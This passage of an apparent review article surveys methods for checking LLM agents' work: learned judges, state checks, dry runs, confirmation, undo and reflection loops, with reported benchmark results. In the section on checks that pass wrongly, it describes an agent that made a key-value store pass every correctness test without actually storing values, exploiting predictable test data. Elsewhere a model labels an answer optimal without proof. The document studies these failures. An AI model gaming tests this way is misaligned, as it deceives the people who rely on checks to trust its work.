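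True future screenshots helped much less on OSWorld. One possible reason is that SimAct returns figures, such as the number of minutes late, which are easier to compare than screenshots.

A simulated copy based on a forecast misses whatever the forecast leaves out, and Hu and colleagues give the examples of unannounced road closures, car parks that fill suddenly and requests the user makes during the trip. Plans made with SimAct also left less time to spare. GPT-6 Sol kept the user waiting less, but the share of appointments it got the user to on time fell from 93% to 75%. Forcing agents to follow the recommendation could also lower their scores. GPT-6 Sol scored 50.7 without simulation and 59.7 when the recommendation was optional, but 40.6 when it had to follow the recommendation, because its own departure times were better than the forecast's. SimAct used 1.7 to 3.3 times as many input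 tokens, and someone first had to build the simulator.

### SWE-RM: judging without running anything

A judge can also assess finished work by reading it. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters to read the complete record of a coding agent's attempt and answer YES or NO to whether it had fixed the issue. If the model gives these answers probabilities $p_Y$ and $p_N$, the score is

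$$r = \frac{p_Y}{p_Y + p_N}$$

The judge's training labels came from running tests, so in effect it predicts a test result without running any code. The record may include output from tests the agent ran itself.

The team made 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified issue and kept the one that the judge scored highest. This raised the success rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Choosing by running model-written tests worked less well, reaching at most 54.6% for Flash and 67.6% for Max. Lin and colleagues' finding that agents' own tests often pass on a wrong fix may explain the difference.

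Given one successful and one failed attempt, SWE-RM scores the successful one higher about 77% of the time. That is useful for ranking attempts but too unreliable for approving a single irreversible action. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make worse choices as the number of attempts grew, because one overrated failure can displace a good fix, an example of the optimizer's curse.

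A judge like this can accept a wrong fix that resembles a right one, and it learns to miss the same errors as the tests used to label its training data. Shum and colleagues saw signs of such errors when they used SWE-RM's scores as a training reward. Agents trained on the scores alone improved quickly at first, then levelled off, which the team attributes to inaccurate scores. Combining the scores with test results gave a final success rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

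The main drawback is having to make 32 attempts and read all of them. Only 12.5% of the attempts fit into 32,000 tokens, and the judge chose best when it had room for 256,000 tokens. The method also needs a separate copy of the project for each attempt, so it cannot protect a live database from the first bad command.

### When the check passes and the result is wrong

After an action, a program can compare the real state with the intended one, as Agent-Diff does with databases, but someone has to specify the intended state first. A check after `mv january.csv archive` might require only that `archive` exists and that `january.csv` is no longer in its old location. If `archive` was already a file, the command overwrites it and the check still passes. Requiring `archive/january.csv` to exist would reveal the mistake, but only after the old file was lost.

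Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that a check is only as good as its match to what people need and to the conditions of real use. A requirement gap, in their terms, is a difference between the written requirements and what people want. A model gap is a difference between the conditions the check assumes and the real ones. An evaluation gap occurs when the check misses a violation of the written requirements.

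In their main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the values. Because the test values followed a predictable pattern, it saved only the pattern's starting number and regenerated the values when asked. The failure involved a requirement gap, because nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its users give it, and a model gap, because real users' values follow no such pattern.

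A formal proof can close the evaluation gap, but it doesn't cover requirements that nobody wrote down. More reviewers add little if they all work from the same documents and assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues support these claims with cases and reasoning, not an experiment. They accept that all the gaps can close for a narrow task, such as adding two 8-bit numbers. For open systems, they recommend discarding bad candidates with checks that use few resources, running realistic, resource-intensive checks on the rest, and then releasing the software to a few users first.

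A second reader can still help if the missing fact is already in the log. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude estimated that the error could have been caught in 74% of runs by an independent judge reading the unused evidence, in 43% by checking beliefs against the environment, and in 21% by tests. Nobody reran the tasks with these checks or had people verify the annotations, so the figures suggest where to look for errors but do not measure how many a real judge would prevent.

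### Dry runs and confirmation

A dry run shows what a command would change without making the changes. It checks the command's effect as well as its preconditions. For example, Terraform can preview what it will delete.

*Cordon* (2026) extends the idea to a whole task. It applies reversible changes to a shadow copy and holds outward-facing actions, such as sending a message, in an outbox. It then checks the complete sequence before making anything real. This added modest delay and some requests for approval. A dry run can miss effects that the tool does not report and changes that other people make before the real run. An agent that needs the result of a held action, such as the reply to an unsent message, also has to wait for it or predict it.

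Confirmation means asking a person before the action runs. Asking every time would waste the person's attention, so the harness needs a way to identify dangerous actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) labels each tool PURE, READ, WRITE or DESTRUCTIVE according to its effect. Agents must confirm irreversible actions and must never repeat an action that creates, sends or pays for something. Labelling takes little work, but one label may not fit every use of a tool. For example, `mv` is destructive only when the destination name belongs to an existing file. Labelling every `mv` as destructive would produce many needless confirmation requests, much as WebOperator flagged many web actions that changed nothing permanent.

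Asking a person to confirm an action doesn't prevent a mistake if the person shares the agent's false assumption, as Grigorev did. A list of what the command would delete gives the person evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that the agent take only reversible actions when nobody is available to answer.

### Undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's context, which the harness can always restore, from the outside world, which it can restore only in part. Restoring one without the other gives the agent new false beliefs. For example, if the harness restores the files but not the context, the agent may believe that a folder it created still exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both together and keeps a memory of the failed attempt so the agent can avoid repeating it.

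Returning to an earlier point does not help if the mistake was already in the plan. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated the mistake.

Payments and sent messages are harder still to reverse. *ACRFence* (2026) reviewed 12 agent frameworks and found widespread problems with the side effects of tool calls. Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse a payment, and the restored agent may issue it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability and that the ability to reverse outside effects, such as payments and deletions, was even rarer.

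Undoing an action also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time, which is hard when `mv` overwrites a file silently. A snapshot taken before the command could restore the file, but the harness has to keep it until someone discovers the loss. Restoring the whole directory would discard any good work done since the snapshot.

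## Reflection loops: when self-criticism corrects a wrong expectation

A reflection loop is meant to keep an agent from repeating a mistake. After a failed attempt, the model writes a criticism of what it did, and the loop adds that criticism to the model's context.

### Reflexion and Self-Refine

Most of these loops are based on two methods published in March 2023. One of them, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), had an agent attempt the same task repeatedly.

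1. The agent attempts the task, in most experiments by the ReAct method.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded. Depending on the task, the evaluator is a simple rule, a set of tests, a comparison with the right answer or another model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record and writes a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do next time.
4. The harness stores the explanation, resets the environment and starts a new attempt with the latest explanations (three at most) in the prompt.

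The Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 rounds, 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, it solved 91.0%, compared with 80.1% for a single attempt by GPT-4.

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes an answer, critiques it, and revises it without feedback from an environment. It repeats this for up to four rounds, with all earlier versions and feedback in view. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 points on average. The gains were largest where people or GPT-4 judged the quality of the writing. GPT-4's score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but its maths score only rose from 92.9 to 93.1. In 94% of the maths cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain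 in maths exceeded five points. A model can apparently detect a dull reply by rereading it, but it often misses errors in its own calculations.

### One failed command

In one of Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It sees both on desk 1, takes the mug and goes looking for a lamp. At desk 2, which has none, it issues `use desklamp 1`, and the game returns "Nothing happens". The agent tries the command again, gets the same result and fails the task.

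In its reflection, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. It was wrong about the order, which doesn't matter. On the next attempt, the agent took the mug first, used the lamp at the same desk and succeeded. The reflection helped by supplying the lamp's location, which the model found in the record when it had to explain the failure.

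Suppose the agent had instead reflected on a predicted outcome. At desk 2, it imagines that `use desklamp 1` turns on the lamp, then checks this result against the task. It has the mug and, in its prediction, the lamp is on, so it finds nothing to criticise. The model might still notice the lamp's real location if it reread the whole record, but the imagined result gives it no reason to do so. The web agent WMA gained little from revising its actions after reading their predicted results.

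Reflection before an action is more promising when the critic has information from outside the current run. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent that checks its plan against a collection of known planning errors, with example runs in which an agent made or avoided each error.

Reflexion's experiments separate the effects of reflecting and running code. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. Running tests without a written reflection left the score at 60%, and doing both raised it to 68%. Each eight-point gap is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at best.

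The tests also have to catch wrong programs. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the loop often stopped too early.

### Self-correction without outside information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their answers unaided. In one condition, the experimenters used the true answer to stop the self-correction loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide whether to change its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

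| Model and test | First answer | Loop stops when the answer is right | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

If the loop stops as soon as the model's answer matches the true one, the model can't abandon a correct answer. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself when to stop, it changed right maths answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and many wrong options looked relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it towards another option.

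Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains had causes other than self-correction. Copies of a model that debated each other scored 83.0% in maths after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%. On one of Self-Refine's writing tasks, the original feedback prompt had described the task better than the original first prompt did. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before self-correction and 75.1 after it.

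Planning is closer to an agent's work. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four types, with up to 15 rounds of criticism from either GPT-4 itself or a program that reliably checks solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For the last column, GPT-4 answered the same prompt up to 15 times without feedback, and the program picked out any correct solution.

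| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program reports only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld in disguised wording | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Colouring a graph | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |

As a critic, GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct graph colourings and 97% of correct plans in the disguised version of Blocksworld, so the loop discarded good answers. In the planning problems, it often misjudged whether an action's preconditions held, so its criticism could repeat the same mistake that produced a bad plan.

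Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters as long as the verifier is reliable, which fits their results on three of the four problem types. In ordinary Blocksworld, however, the model solved 27 more problems when told its first error than when told only that it was wrong, and 19 more than with fresh attempts. Even self-criticism helped there, though less than retrying with a reliable check.

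GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and models trained to reason often correct themselves mid-answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in the reasoning of various open models. Even models not trained in long reasoning regularly corrected these errors, which suggests that such training strengthens an existing ability. This weakens the general claim in Huang and colleagues' title, though further reasoning still cannot supply a fact that the model has not observed.

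A model told to reflect may not do so. In a pilot experiment in *ReFlect* (2026), prompted reflection changed the approach in 1 of 60 runs with a Qwen model and in none of 60 with Llama-3.3-70B. The one change replaced a wrong answer with another. On household tasks and finance questions, all of Qwen's reflections were boilerplate, with lines such as "No contradictions with earlier steps."

### When correct feedback is not enough

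In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models nearly ideal outside feedback. When a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini received the attempt, the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution, and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds. The nine tasks covered maths, science and general knowledge.

Specific feedback helped a great deal. On AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 when it received explanations and 14 when it learned only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly, and even the best models remained 15 to 25 points short on AIME.

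A judge model attributed 63% to 100% of the remaining errors by Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, to failures to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figures come from tests with few unsolved problems. Jiang and colleagues describe these failures as resistance, but some may have a different cause, because a model can accept a correction and still be unable to carry out the next step. Neither confidence in the first answer nor familiarity with the topic explained the failures. Discarding answers the model had already tried improved scores but did not eliminate the failures.

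### Reflecting compared with trying again

A reflecting agent gets another attempt as well as a reflection, so the fair comparison is with an agent that simply tries again. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of agent the same first attempt and up to six attempts in total. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks, and WebShop, the simulated shop. VEX² is the team's own method.

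| Test and model | Plain retrying | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.0 | 51.0 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39.0 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 |

Reflexion did better than plain retrying in four settings and worse in two. With GPT-5.4 nano, its gain was 16 points (95% interval 8 to 25), so reflection clearly helped there, even though Shinn and colleagues found no benefit on WebShop in 2023.

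The original experiments may have understated how well plain retrying works. Shinn and colleagues tested it on HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and their retrying agents never solved a question they had failed the first time. When Bai and colleagues ran 100 HotPotQA questions with GPT-4o-mini, plain retrying raised success from 36% to 50%, and Reflexion finished at 49%.

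In an ALFWorld experiment, an agent solved 76.1% of tasks when it always saw its stored reflections, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the harness hid them before a random quarter of attempts. These differences could be due to chance, but the solved tasks also differed between the first two conditions. The agent solved 15 tasks only with reflections and 13 only without them.

Reflection helps partly by discouraging repetition. In the runs where the harness sometimes hid the reflections, the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions in about 38% of attempts without reflections and 11% with them. No exact repeat succeeded. But a wrong diagnosis can commit every later attempt to the same mistake. In one WebShop task, the reflecting agent kept its explanation of the first failure for five more attempts and never succeeded, while the retrying agent chose a different product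 and succeeded on its second attempt.

VEX² tries to avoid this by writing several possible explanations and dividing the remaining attempts among them. It beat plain retrying in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17.0 points. The study gave both methods the same number of attempts but not the same number of tokens, so plain retrying might have done better with an equal token budget.

*DecompGym* (2026) provides stronger evidence for reflection and uses newer models. Twelve models wrote programs for 81 optimisation problems, using a prescribed method that splits each problem into smaller ones. In the 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection solved 94, while one fresh attempt solved 67. After up to ten attempts, the totals were 117 and 110.

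The benefit of reflection depended heavily on the feedback. When a judge named a fault in the method, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the feedback was only that the solution missed the target, the next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to cut ordered pieces from as little stock as possible. Its program found the best answer but labelled it optimal without proving it. Ten attempts from scratch all made this mistake, but the first attempt after reflection added the missing check.

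Much of the overall advantage came from this one model and this one fault. If unproven claims of optimality had counted as passes, reflection's lead after one retry would have shrunk from 27 problems to 8. The reflecting agent also received its previous program, which could account for some of the gain. Reflection increased token use for nine of the eleven models with comparable records. Claude Sonnet 5 used 27% more tokens but finished sooner on average because it needed fewer attempts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved every problem on the first attempt, so they never had to reflect.

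Frequent reflection within a single attempt is harder to justify. The scores published in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) correspond to 92 of 165 tasks solved without reflection, 91 with it, and 93 when the agent reflected only at the most critical steps. Two intermediate settings did worse than all three.

### Comparing the expected result with the real one

Some methods have the agent write down what it expects before it acts, so that wrong expectations become visible. *PreAct* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added such predictions to ReAct and told the model to reconsider its plan when the observation differed. With GPT-4, success rose from 68.0% to 78.0% on household tasks and from 37.5% to 43.1% on operating-system tasks. It stayed at 51.3% on database tasks and fell from 29.0% to 24.9% on puzzles, where the model refused to answer more often. When both ReAct and PreAct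 also used Reflexion, the predictions added two points or less with GPT-4.

In one database task, both agents used the same wrong column name. The ReAct agent kept using it, while the predicting agent looked up the real names. But Fu and colleagues did not try replacing the predictions with filler text, so extra text or reasoning could explain part of the gain.

*Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of written expectations. It describes a small model trained to check each action of a phone agent. The checker writes the action's preconditions and intended effect, compares them with screenshots from before and after, and judges whether the step worked and served the task. If not, the agent receives the reason. On 117 tasks, one agent's successes rose from 34 to 54 and another's from 25 to 42. With a checker trained on the same data but without written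 conditions, the agents completed 49 and 35 tasks. Written expectations therefore account for 5 of the first agent's 20 extra successes and 7 of the second's 17, and the rest came from having a trained checker.

General models were less balanced judges. In a separate test on 1,082 recorded steps, GPT-5.2 rejected 95% of the bad steps but also 49% of the good ones, much as GPT-4 tended to reject correct plans. Q-Reflector accepted 87% of good steps and rejected 76% of bad ones. Q-Reflector sees both screenshots when it writes the intended effect, so the real outcome could influence the expectation it states. Small changes are another difficulty. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a click that only moves the text cursor, and proposes listing every visible change before judging the action.

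An agent can also use a mismatch between prediction and outcome to decide when to replan. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent that replanned only when its partner's behaviour contradicted its prediction replanned twice per episode and earned about the same reward as agents that replanned 43 to 169 times. For repeated tasks, a computer-use system also named *PreAct* (2026) replays stored actions without calling the model as long as each screen matches a stored prediction, and returns control to the model when a screen does not match.

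These comparisons catch only differences that someone thought to predict, so they could miss the silent overwriting in the file task. The expectation can also come from outside the agent. *Outcome Monitors* derives its rules from normal runs or published tool descriptions, so the agent's false beliefs cannot distort them.

### False lessons

Mistakes in a reflection can persist after the attempt that produced it. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) describes a method that turns past tool calls into written advice, and gives examples of bad advice. In one set of successful calls, every doctor's name happened to include a title, so the method stored the rule "Always use a professional title". In another case, a tool behaved inconsistently, but the method attributed the problem to the agent entering the wrong device name.

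The rule about titles is hard to unlearn because an agent that follows it keeps succeeding and never finds out that the title was unnecessary. If an agent wrongly blames itself for a tool's fault, it may keep changing an input that was correct.

Pooling several attempts before drawing a lesson should reduce such errors. *Learning Stateful Predictive Knowledge From Experience* (2026) tests this on an icy grid, where a move sometimes carries the agent in the wrong direction. After one fall, the agent might blame its choice of move when the ice was the cause. The agent worked out how the ice behaved by combining outcomes from several attempts that passed through the same square. Pooling requires repeated attempts, which an agent working on a live database may not get.

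An agent can also correct a false lesson by continuing to observe. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) examined 119 successful runs by language models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players must discover. The models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about how the games worked and later corrected 451 of them (76%). This rate excludes failed runs, where wrong conclusions probably lasted longer.
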